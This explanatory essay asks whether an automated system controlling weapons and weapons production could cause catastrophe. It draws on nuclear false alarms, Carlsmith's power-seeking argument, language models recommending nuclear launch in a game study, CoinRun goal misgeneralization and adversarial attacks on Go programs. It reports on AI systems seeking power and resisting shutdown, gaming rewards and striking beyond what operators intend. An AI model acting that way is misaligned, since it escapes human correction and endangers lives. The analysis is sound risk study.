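# Could an expert system in charge of weapons and industrial production fail catastrophically?

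## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a set of facts. Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford University introduced such programs around 1965. Their early examples were Dendral, which identified unknown organic molecules, and Mycin, which diagnosed infectious diseases. Industry took up the idea in the 1980s. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure its VAX machines and another called SID to generate 93% of the logic gates in the VAX 9000's processor. The name later fell out of fashion, but ordinary business software still uses rule engines of the same kind.

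These programs were narrow but often good within their fields, and that kind of competence tempts organisations to hand jobs over to them. Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, recalled in the interview *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that the earliest expert systems "outperformed most humans". That can only be true of the specialised tasks their makers wrote rules for, and it fits Cohen's broader observation that sixty years of AI had shown specialisation to be easy and generality hard.

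Suppose a government puts one system in charge of both its weapons and the factories that make them. The system might run on hand-written rules or on a modern trained model. It has ordinary faults, such as a rule that does not fit the situation or a goal that leaves out something people care about, but it has no malice or superhuman intelligence. The question is whether its faults could cause a catastrophe.

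### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and the rules, and the inference engine matches the rules against the facts. Consider a small system for air defence with two rules:

- **Identification rule:** if an aircraft is approaching and sends no friendly identification code, then it is hostile.
- **Supply rule:** if a hostile aircraft is present and the stock of interceptor missiles is below 200, then order 50 more.

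The initial facts are that an aircraft is approaching, that it sends no code, and that 180 missiles are in stock. The engine searches for a rule whose conditions all appear among the facts. The supply rule does not qualify yet because the knowledge base records no hostile aircraft. The conditions of the identification rule are met, so the engine applies it and adds the fact that the aircraft is hostile. On the next pass, both conditions of the supply rule hold, and the factory receives an order for 50 missiles. The engine then finds no rule that it has not already applied to these facts, so it stops.

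This procedure, which runs from facts to conclusions, is called forward chaining. The alternative, backward chaining, starts from a possible conclusion, such as that the factory should make more missiles, and searches for facts that would support it, asking the user if necessary. Forward chaining suits a changing situation because each new report can lead to new conclusions without anyone asking a question.

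The system concluded that the aircraft was "hostile", stored that conclusion as a fact, and from then on gave it as much weight as a radar report. If the aircraft was actually an airliner with a broken transmitter, nothing in this system would detect the mistake, and the missile order would still go ahead. More elaborate expert systems attach probabilities to their rules, or withdraw a conclusion when a fact it depends on changes. Both refinements help, but only with the kinds of doubt and change that the designers provided for. The reasoning can be inspected, however. Many expert systems can list the rules they applied, and an engineer reading such a list would soon trace the order for 50 missiles back to the missing code.

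Rules can also contradict one another. Some of SID's rules did, and settings for speed and chip area determined which rule it followed. Such settings are a simple example of an objective, the quantity or condition that engineers build or train a system to achieve.

To build a learned system, engineers choose a mathematical model with many adjustable values, supply examples or rewards, and run a training procedure that alters the values until the outputs score well. Specialists don't write a list of rules for it. A learned counterpart of the identification rule might take in radar and radio data and output a probability that the aircraft is hostile. If the model treats a missing code as suspicious, that association came from the training data. Such a system can pick up patterns that no specialist could put into words, but there is no list of applied rules to print when something goes wrong.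 Today's language-model agents are learned systems that use a model trained largely on text to plan and carry out tasks with software tools.

Rule-based and learned systems are often combined. For example, a trained classifier might output "hostile, 94% likely", and a hand-written rule then determines what follows. Strictly speaking, "expert system" refers only to the rule-based part, but the question also applies to learned systems, which in 2026 are more likely to be put in charge of weapons and industrial production.

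### Joint authority and the decision cycle

Joint authority is the power to decide, without case-by-case human approval, both what factories make and how weapons are used. Some systems deal with only one of these. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, mention the automatic anti-missile guns that dozens of countries have fitted to their naval vessels, and DART, a planning tool that the US military used to schedule logistics during the first Gulf War. The guns fire by themselves but cannot order ammunition, and DART had no weapons to fire.

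The definition depends heavily on the words "case-by-case." A system still has joint authority if a general approved its rules last year or could step in when something looked wrong. It does not have joint authority if an officer must approve each production order and each strike. An officer who approves everything unread is harder to classify, because the officer is formally making decisions that the system makes in practice.

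A system with joint authority works in a cycle:

1. It reads the situation, from sensor reports, stock records and intelligence.
2. It compares that reading with its objective.
3. It allocates production, setting factories to make more of one thing and less of another.
4. It uses weapons, or holds them back.
5. It observes the results.
6. It repeats the process, with those results as part of the new situation.

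In the air defence example, the approaching aircraft and the 180 missiles are part of the reading, the figure of 200 is a crude objective, and the order for 50 is an allocation. A fuller version would also have a rule for firing, and would count the missiles left and the aircraft still flying before repeating the cycle. A decision to fire may take seconds and a missile may take months to build, so the weapons side can complete the cycle thousands of times before a single production order arrives.

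### When an error grows

Because the results of one cycle feed the next, a mistake can outlive the decision that it first spoiled. A self-reinforcing failure is one whose effects make the next error larger or more likely. Engineers describe the strength of such a loop by its gain, the number by which one full cycle multiplies an existing error. If the error at the start is *e*₀ and the gain is *g*, then after *n* cycles the error is

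*e*ₙ = *e*₀ × *g*ⁿ

Suppose the system believes an opponent has ten more missile launchers than really exist. With a gain of 1.2, the error grows to about 62 launchers after ten cycles and about 383 after twenty. With a gain of 0.8, it shrinks to about one launcher after ten cycles and nearly zero after twenty. Whether the error grows or shrinks depends on whether the gain is above or below one. The length of each cycle determines how long people have to notice. At a gain of 1.2, the error doubles in just under four cycles, which is just under four hours if each cycle lasts an hour and just under four months if each lasts a month.

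The gain of the whole loop is the product of the gains of its steps. For example, a 10% overestimate of the threat might lead to 15% too much production (a gain of 1.5), which leads to 12% too much military activity (0.8), which provokes reactions that inflate the next threat estimate by 12% (1.0). The product is 1.2, so the error grows. If better sensors or a cautious operator reduced the last gain to 0.8, the product would be 0.96 and the error would slowly shrink, even though the gain of the production step was still 1.5.

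Even when the gain *g* is below one, the total error can grow large if new mistakes keep arriving. If each cycle adds an error *b*, the total settles at *b* / (1 − *g*). With ten imaginary launchers added per cycle, the total levels off at 50 when the gain is 0.8 and at 200 when it is 0.95.

The formula simplifies in other ways too. Real gains change with the situation, and growth stops when the factories run out of steel or somebody cuts the power, so a gain above one does not guarantee a disaster. A disaster could also happen without a gain above one, because a single mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could lead its human leaders to retaliate before the system had completed a second cycle.

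### What counts as a catastrophe

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) gives an influential but loose definition of a global catastrophe. A disaster that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would qualify, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed, but one that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars would not. Bostrom and Cirkovic saw no need for a precise cut-off between the two.

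The vagueness is a problem for weapons because plausible scenarios fall inside that range. Maas and colleagues make this point about military AI, where projected deaths may reach hundreds of thousands or a few million, but not clearly more. They therefore chose a lower bound of one million deaths, which is within the range. The deaths must result from one event or a series of directly connected events, occur within minutes to several years, and span several regions of the world. "Catastrophe" has that meaning from here on.

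Maas and colleagues acknowledge that any such threshold is contestable, and theirs has a geographical condition that excludes some terrible events. The Taiping Rebellion and the famine of the Great Leap Forward are both on Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes, with more than 10 million deaths each, but both took place largely within China. A system that devastated only one country would not meet the threshold either. The phrase "directly connected" broadens the definition to include a wider war that follows from the first strikes. Whether a system could reach the threshold also depends on which weapons it controls. Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons could do so in the near term, given the limits and costs of production, and see much more potential for global catastrophe where AI and nuclear weapons intersect.

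The threshold is still far below an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns only existential catastrophes.

### Whether the system has to be an agent

William Uther, another expert interviewed about AI risk, expected problems that were less "Terminator" and more "Sorcerer's apprentice", according to a reader's comment on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. In Goethe's poem, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but cannot remember the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and then two brooms fetch water. Uther thought such problems less worrying because the AI is generally not trying to hurt anyone. The reader disagreed, saying Uther had not considered all the ways such obedient machines could go wrong. The computer scientist Alan Bundy has likewise argued that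 unintelligent machines are the ones to fear.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the most careful argument for AI catastrophe, however, concerns a different sort of machine, one with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as engineering or military strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of how the world works to choose the actions that would best serve the system's objectives, and carrying them out. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict roughly what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. A system with all three properties and a flawed objective would have a reason to acquire power and resist being switched off, because power is useful for almost any objective. Carlsmith first put the chance of such an existential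 catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

The two-rule air defence system clearly does not qualify. A larger system with joint authority might qualify in part. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. A production planner whose model covered steel, missiles and targets, but not the people able to shut it down, would also be a planner without strategic awareness. Being written as rules would not disqualify a system, since Carlsmith points out that all complex thought consists of many simple if-then steps.

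Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because, he argues, other systems may do a great deal of harm, but the power they already have limits it, and they will not fight back when people try to stop them. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it became existential. This is a good argument, but joint authority weakens the first point, because a system that already commands arsenals and arms factories does not need to seek power to kill a million people. The second point, that such a system would not fight back, still holds, so anyone who fears it has to explain why nobody would stop it in time.

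Part of the disagreement is about what the word "agent" means. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post by the research group Convergence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), contrasts two views. On one, an agent must have the right internal states, for example something like beliefs, desires and intentions. On the other, made famous by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, anything is an agent if treating it as a rational one reliably predicts its behaviour. An operator might predict the missile system quite well by assuming it "wants" 200 interceptors, so a generous reader of Dennett could call it an agent. The arithmetic of gain is the same on either view. The post also sets Carlsmith's agentic risk beside intentional risk (malicious use), structural risk (arms races, for example) and accidental risk (from interactions of complex systems, for example). A self-reinforcing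 failure under joint authority is mainly an accidental risk, although an arms race could well be why a government granted the authority.

A more direct objection to Carlsmith's requirements is that the machine itself need not have planning or awareness. Capability is enough if people supply the rest, through malice or institutional failure. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no strategy of its own; its makers did the planning. One can reply that this only moves the agency, since the humans and the machine together still have all three of Carlsmith's properties. But it matters in practice whether a human or a machine does the planning. Police and intelligence services can watch or arrest a human planner, and one person can direct only a limited number of machines. The danger could also arrive earlier, before anyone has built a machine that plans for itself.

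This challenge is more convincing for malice than for institutional failure, because a dictator who directs a capable system supplies the strategy it lacks. A careless defence ministry gives the system authority and little attention, but no strategy for disaster. The harm then has to come from errors in the system's own rules or training, and from their effects as they pass through the cycle.

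## How rule-based systems fail in unforeseen situations

The rules in an expert system cover the situations that its designers thought of. In other situations, the system usually does not stop or warn anyone. It applies whichever rule the new facts happen to match, and the result can be absurd even though no part has broken. Engineers call this kind of sudden failure brittleness.

### The moonrise argument

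On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon, and the warning system reported a possible Soviet missile attack. Thompson built a general argument on this incident in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay written in Edinburgh in the 1980s. At the time, planners were discussing launch on warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles as soon as sensors detect an enemy launch. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had recently installed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets. People could hardly judge a warning in that time, so leaving the decision to an expert system was appealing.

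Thompson's case against doing so has five steps:

1. An automated system follows a specification, which lists kinds of situation and gives an action for each. Software is "correct" if it conforms to that list.
2. The system's judgements are therefore reliable only if the list covers every circumstance that could affect them.
3. For a job like missile warning, nobody can write such a list. The inputs are ambiguous signals, their meaning depends on context, and there are too many contexts to foresee.
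4. Sooner or later, then, the system will apply a rule where it does not belong, even with perfect hardware and correct software.
5. In most jobs people discover such mistakes in use and repair them. After a mistaken nuclear launch there may be nobody left to make the repair.

Thompson concludes that such a system needs human supervision, and that nobody should install one where supervision is impossible.

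A harmless example from the essay is a billing program whose one rule is to subtract the units a customer has already paid for from the units used, and send a bill for the rest. A customer who has used nothing since the last payment receives a bill for £0.00. The program did what its specification required, but nobody had thought about that customer. Thompson sees the same fault in the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. By this account, the computers running the power grid worked exactly to specification, but the specification did not cover one combination of generator problems. The wrong rules applied, their effects produced further situations that nobody had anticipated, and the grid collapsed.

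Simulation does not solve the problem, because the people who write the simulator work from the same list of situations. If the moon is missing from the specification, it will be missing from the simulator too. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, makes a similar point about mathematical proof. A "proof of correctness" shows only that a program matches its specification, so a proof about the Thule software could have succeeded even if the specification left out the moon.

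The weakest step in Thompson's argument is the demand for a complete list. Human judges do not have one either, and a warning system that made a serious mistake once in ten thousand years might be good enough. Thompson treats "infallible" and "reliable" as synonyms, but the argument shows only that mistakes will happen. The verdict, "Not now, not in five years, not ever", also depends on how often they happen.

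Designers can also write a default rule that makes the system do nothing and call a person when no other rule fits. They don't have to predict every event to write this rule. But it doesn't help when an unforeseen event fits one of the other rules, as at Thule, where the warning system classified the moon as a missile.

### Six rules and the moon

Suppose that a system with joint authority over weapons and factories has these six rules:

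1. If the radar receives an echo from the northern sky that matches no known aircraft or satellite, record a missile with certainty 0.7.
2. If the next sweep of the radar finds the same object, combine the two certainties.
3. If the certainty reaches 0.9, raise the alert to its highest level.
4. If the alert is at its highest level, switch the factories from civilian goods to missiles.
5. If the object is still there ten minutes later, record that an attack is under way.
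6. If an attack is under way, fire.

Suppose an expert system controls weapons and factories, and its radar detects the rising moon. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, and a radar that sends pulses more often than that can match the echo to a later pulse. The moon then appears to be a few thousand kilometres away instead of 384,000. It matches no known aircraft or satellite, so the system records a missile with certainty 0.7. The next sweep detects it again, which raises the combined certainty to 0.91. The system raises the alert level and sends the factories new orders. Ten minutes later the moon is still in the sky, so the system records an attack and fires.

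A committee could have approved every one of these rules. Real missiles would produce unexplained echoes from the north, two detections are usually more reliable than one, and waiting ten minutes seems cautious. The wait would have protected the system from a short burst of radio interference, but not from the moon, which stays in view for longer than that. Even if an officer managed to block the firing, the factories would keep making missiles after the moon had set, because none of the six rules lowers the alert.

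### Counting the same evidence twice

The figure of 0.91 comes from a formula that the developers of Mycin, the medical expert system, used to combine two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion:

*c* = *c*₁ + *c*₂(1 − *c*₁)

Under this formula, two readings of 0.7 give 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91, because the second reading removes 70% of the 0.3 doubt left by the first. The calculation is reasonable if the readings can go wrong only for separate reasons. Two sweeps by one radar cannot meet that condition, since whatever causes an error in the first will probably cause one in the second. If later sweeps add no information, the certainty should stay at 0.7, but the formula keeps raising it, to more than 99.9% after six sweeps.

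The usual way to avoid counting related evidence more than once is to put it into one rule, but whoever writes the rule has to know that the evidence is related. The connection may be somewhere nobody thought to look. Borning describes how a fire in a single tray of electrical cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

The American missile warning system had both good and bad examples of duplication. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the main command posts received sensor data on submarine-launched missiles directly, along with an analysis of the same data from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. If both displays showed missiles, a duty officer could infer that the computers agreed, but would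 learn little more about whether the sensors were right. Using two kinds of sensor gave a better check. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket engine, while radars on the ground detected the missile itself. Sunlight might cause a false reading in the satellites and the moon might cause one in a radar, but a single natural event is unlikely to cause both.

Some proposals would have saved time by not waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning. Borning discusses one by the physicist Richard Garwin, who suggested launching about 50 missiles on the evidence of infrared satellites alone.

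Even reports from separate sources can combine to give a false picture. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. According to Borning, the jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. If each report had counted as evidence of war with a certainty of 0.5, the formula for combining certainties would have produced 0.94. Because the formula can only raise a certainty, enough ordinary events misread as evidence of war would bring the result close to 1.

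### Why most alarms would be false

A system that combined its evidence perfectly would still have to deal with the rarity of attacks. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one quiet hour out of 10,000, or a little less than once a year. These figures sound excellent. The chance that an alarm is right is

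(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

which is about 1%. Counting the hours makes the reason easier to see. In 100 million hours there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A rule that fired weapons at every alarm would therefore be wrong about 99 times in 100.

If a second, equally accurate sensor also raises the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from about 1% to about 99%, provided that the two sensors' errors have different causes. If the second sensor repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance remains about 1%. Treating one sensor as two is therefore a much more serious error here than you would expect from the difference between 0.7 and 0.91.

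No one knows the true hourly chance of nuclear attack, but harmless signals are common. Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors. It held another 147, about eight a month, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four events, none of them an attack, went to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers.

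The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raises the hourly chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm from the same single sensor is correct about 91% of the time. A fixed rule for responding to alarms will then be wrong either in the crisis or in peacetime. Designers could let the rule depend on the level of tension, but they would need to know how tense the situation was and whether false alarms also become more frequent in a crisis. Borning expected governments to switch on launch on warning only during crises, so an unreliable system would start operating when a mistake was most dangerous.

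### Four false alerts

Accounts of the 1960 alarm differ. Borning writes that the system indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and Thompson that verification took 15 to 20 minutes. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues for the US Defense Department, reports that moon echoes appeared in one of the radar's beams and that the system predicted no points of impact. NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, both treated the alarm as false. This account is probably more reliable, since the study drew on the military's own records. It also dates the alarm to only five days after the Thule station began operating. Engineers later added filters to remove the moon's echoes.

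On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. The press blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. In an explanation sent to the White House, included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at other command posts noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. They ruled the warning false in less than six minutes.

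The next major failure came on 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles from submarines and then, 18 seconds later, more. Controllers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any, but about 100 B-52 crews still received orders to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater list three clues that convinced the officers that the data were wrong:

- the sensors had detected no missiles
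- the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce
- different command posts had different numbers on their screens

The cause was a 46-cent chip in a computer that prepared messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and the system used none of the standard checks for corrupted messages. Three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the error happened again and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

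A rule against illogical patterns would have stopped the 1980 alarm but probably not the 1979 one, which came from test software simulating a plausible attack. Officers exposed both as false by comparing the display with the sensors. The comparison takes little human insight, and a programmer could write it as a rule. Strategic Air Command soon instructed its duty officers in writing to make it, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The officers' advantage was that they thought of the comparison before their instructions required it.

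The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The screen rated the alert's reliability as "highest", according to the BBC's interview with the duty officer, *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm. The designers had foreseen this kind of problem. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that they pointed the satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would weaken reflections from clouds and snow. But that night the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up to produce the strongest possible reflection. The system had entered service only the year before, and this may have been the first such alignment.

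Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. In Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he also recalled that Soviet ground radars showed no attack. He found the alert suspiciously clear because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, and he was not sure this was possible under the circumstances. If all those levels worked on data from one satellite, passing them was much weaker evidence than passing the same number of independent checks. Petrov reported a malfunction, although his instructions were to rely on the computer. He told the BBC that he had never been certain, and put the odds at 50-50.

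*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives reasons to think that nuclear war was further away than in the popular story, in which Petrov prevented it. An alarm could have led Soviet leaders to issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but launched nothing. They would then normally have waited for confirmation, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov stopped a false report at the start of a long procedure with several further chances to stop it. The system with six rules has no such stages, so ten minutes of sunlight would have been enough to make it launch.

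The alarms of 1960 and 1983 fit Thompson's argument closely, because in both cases working equipment misread a natural event. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support it less well, because they began with a testing mistake and a broken chip, causes that Thompson sets aside. But in both of those cases the designers had also failed to provide for what would happen next.

### Whether more rules and more experience close the gaps

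Each alarm led to repairs, which gives some support to the argument that enough repairs would eventually leave few surprises. Filters at Thule stopped the moon from causing false alarms. NORAD built a separate test centre for 16 million dollars, changed the format of its test messages and added error checks. The Soviet Union apparently launched more satellites to view the missile fields from a second angle. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable. Borning accepts that routine operation quickly reveals problems like the one with the moon.

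A rule written after one unforeseen error may not prevent the next. After 1960, an obvious new rule would be to ignore any object without a predicted point of impact. But in October 1979 a radar on the west coast detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and the system reported both a launch and an impact. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the path of one seemed to lead to the United States. The new rule would not have excluded either object. GAO wrote of such errors that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Forden points out that only seven months separated the test-software alarm from the chip failure. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known causes of false reports but that false reports had not stopped.

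Stricter rules also make a real attack easier to miss, because a condition that blocks false alarms can block a real one too. If Petrov's reasoning were turned into a rule to ignore fewer than ten missiles, an enemy who learned of it could fire nine. The rule also would not have helped if the clouds had produced hundreds of apparent launches instead of five.

Nuclear crises are rare, so a system's record in them is weak evidence of its reliability. Suppose a system has come through ten crises without a serious failure. If the crises were similar and independent, this record would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 26% per crisis. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crises without a failure. Borning notes that, as far as the public knew, American and Soviet systems had never operated while both sides were on high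 alert. He raised a similar problem about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed American missile shield that no one could have tested fully without a nuclear war.

So the reply works well for billing programs but badly for launch decisions, and it is weakened further because repairs can cause new faults. Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50% of software corrections introduce a new error. If each faulty correction adds one error, which must also be corrected, removing 100 errors takes between 125 and 200 corrections. This is manageable, but only for errors that somebody finds. A faulty correction delayed the first space shuttle launch. Programmers had fixed a timing fault, and their fix created a 1 in 67 chance that the shuttle's computers would start out of step with one another. The problem arose from having several computers, which were there to make the shuttle more reliable.

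### Why large sets of rules are hard to maintain

XCON, Digital Equipment's program for configuring computers to order, shows what this upkeep involves in a factory. It started in about 1980 with some 750 rules. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and roughly half of them changed every year as the company introduced new products and corrected old mistakes. XCON still produced satisfactory results, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to change, and Digital began rewriting it in a new language with a stricter structure.

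Rules use one another's conclusions, so a change to one may affect others that the person making it has never read. A system with 750 rules has about 281,000 pairs that could interact, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but nobody can tell which ones do by reading a single rule.

Even the six rules about the moon can cause problems. Suppose an engineer tries to prevent another false alarm by reducing the certainty of a single echo from 0.7 to 0.6. Two sweeps now give 0.84, which is too low to raise the alert, so the change seems to work. But a third sweep gives 0.94, so the moon still triggers the alert, one sweep later than before. Another department may also have written a rule that moves ammunition to the coast when the certainty reaches 0.65. That rule used to apply after one sweep but now needs two, so the ammunition would also move later in a real attack.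 Neither department could find this problem by checking only its own rule.

XCON processed new customer orders all the time, so a faulty rule soon produced a visibly wrong configuration, which a technician could usually fix with a different cable or cabinet. But the maintainers of a weapons system would have no past nuclear attacks on which to test a changed rule for recognising one.

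## How learned systems fail in unfamiliar conditions

Engineers could train a classifier on thousands of radar recordings of missiles, aircraft, satellites and the moon, and it would learn to tell them apart without anyone writing a rule about the moon. It might also recognise an object that appears in none of the recordings, because the object resembles several that do. But if a new object looks more like examples of another kind than of its own, the classifier can misidentify it.

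### Distribution shift

If *p*(*x*) is the share of training examples that show situation *x*, and *L*(*x*) is the cost of the model's error in that situation, the training procedure tries to reduce the average cost

Σ *p*(*x*) *L*(*x*)

In use, situations occur with frequencies *q*(*x*) that differ from the training frequencies *p*(*x*), so the average loss that matters is Σ *q*(*x*) *L*(*x*). The difference between *p* and *q* is called distribution shift. If a situation never occurs in training, *p*(*x*) is zero, and even a huge error there adds nothing to the sum that training reduces, Σ *p*(*x*) *L*(*x*).

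Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of familiar objects and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If one test case in a thousand is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is 1.04%, which will look excellent in a test report. Now suppose a war begins, and enemy decoys, jamming and smoke over the cameras make half of the objects unfamiliar. The same classifier now has an error rate of 20.5%.

A classifier calculates an output for every input, so it has no direct equivalent of a default rule that calls a person when no other rule applies. Engineers can add a second program to detect unfamiliar inputs, but if they train it on examples, it may miss kinds of unfamiliar input that weren't in those examples.

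An experiment on nuclear decisions shows how small the change in conditions can be. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put the same decision to nine language models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The model advised Alpha, an invented country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none. A launch would win at once, and Beta could not retaliate. In one version Alpha was losing, in another the two sides were level, and in the third Alpha was certain to win without launching. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and version 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in these shares of its runs:

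| Language of the prompt | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |

The language the model reasoned in affected the launch rate more than the language of the question. With Alpha winning and the prompt in English, telling the model to do all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, while telling it to do so in Japanese gave a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, and four of those five launched in at least 83% of runs in every condition.

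The launch rates are weak evidence of how a model would act in real command. Touchent made launching the best move, left civilians out of the prompt and presented the scenario as an academic game, because several models refused to answer a direct question. The differences between languages are harder to attribute to this setup, since the decision was the same each time. Developers usually test the safety of their models in English, and here an English test would not have predicted the Japanese result. Japanese made the model more restrained, so a buyer who tested it in Japanese and operated it in English would have found it less restrained than expected.

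### Competent pursuit of the wrong aim

A learned system can also keep its skills in new conditions while pursuing something its makers never wanted. This is called goal misgeneralization. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, often without touching the coin.

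During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same points, so the training did not favour the first over the second. More training of the same kind would not have helped. The agents in a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, but the coin was on the right in every level.

The researchers wanted the system to get the coin and gave points only for that, so the scoring did not cause the failure. This failure therefore differs from reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted.

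Something similar could happen to a system trained in a military simulator. Suppose that the system is rewarded for ending each simulated war, and that every one ends when the enemy's launchers have been destroyed. In a real war, the enemy offers a ceasefire with half of its launchers intact. A system that has learned to destroy launchers will keep finding and hitting them. This error is harder to notice than a bill for £0.00, because the operators will see an impressive record of accurate strikes, which looks like success until somebody asks why the war is still going on.

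Researchers have found remedies for CoinRun that work fairly well. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and learned to collect them anywhere. A little variety in training was enough for it to generalize well beyond its examples, which no hand-written rule does by itself. In another method, reported in the 2023 study, the agent kept learning on the altered levels without receiving any points there, and it also went for the coin.

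But the researchers knew which coincidence to break, because they could see the coin on the screen and had chosen its position. The builders of the military simulator would have to realise that destroyed launchers and peace always occurred together in their scenarios. That takes the same kind of foresight that Thompson thought impossible for people writing a specification, though the builders would need less of it, since they only have to vary the right feature rather than list every case.

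CoinRun agents are also much simpler than the systems a government would buy in 2026. They learn only from points, whereas an operator can tell a language model that the aim is peace. That should make a crude confusion between launchers and peace less likely, but subtler ones are still possible because the model must rely on its training to interpret the instruction in situations the training never included.

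### Weaknesses that an opponent can find

So far the unfamiliar conditions have arisen by accident, but in war an opponent will look for them on purpose. The clearest evidence of what such a search can find comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

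The attackers beat the Go program KataGo without playing well. In the best-known method, the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

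Average performance is the wrong measure of a weapon's reliability, because an enemy can seek out the rare conditions in which it fails. A game-playing program that blunders in one position in a million will look almost perfect in ordinary games, but an opponent who knows that position and can steer the game towards it will win nearly every time.

The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, which showed that programs from different makers shared a weakness. Having a second learned system check the first improves safety only if the two fail for different reasons, as with two missile sensors.

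The obvious response is to find the weakness and train it away. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- training the program on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack
- training it against one new attacker after another
- replacing its neural network with one of a different design

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker that the researchers then trained specifically against the improved program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the cyclic one, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples without fully learning what was wrong with them.

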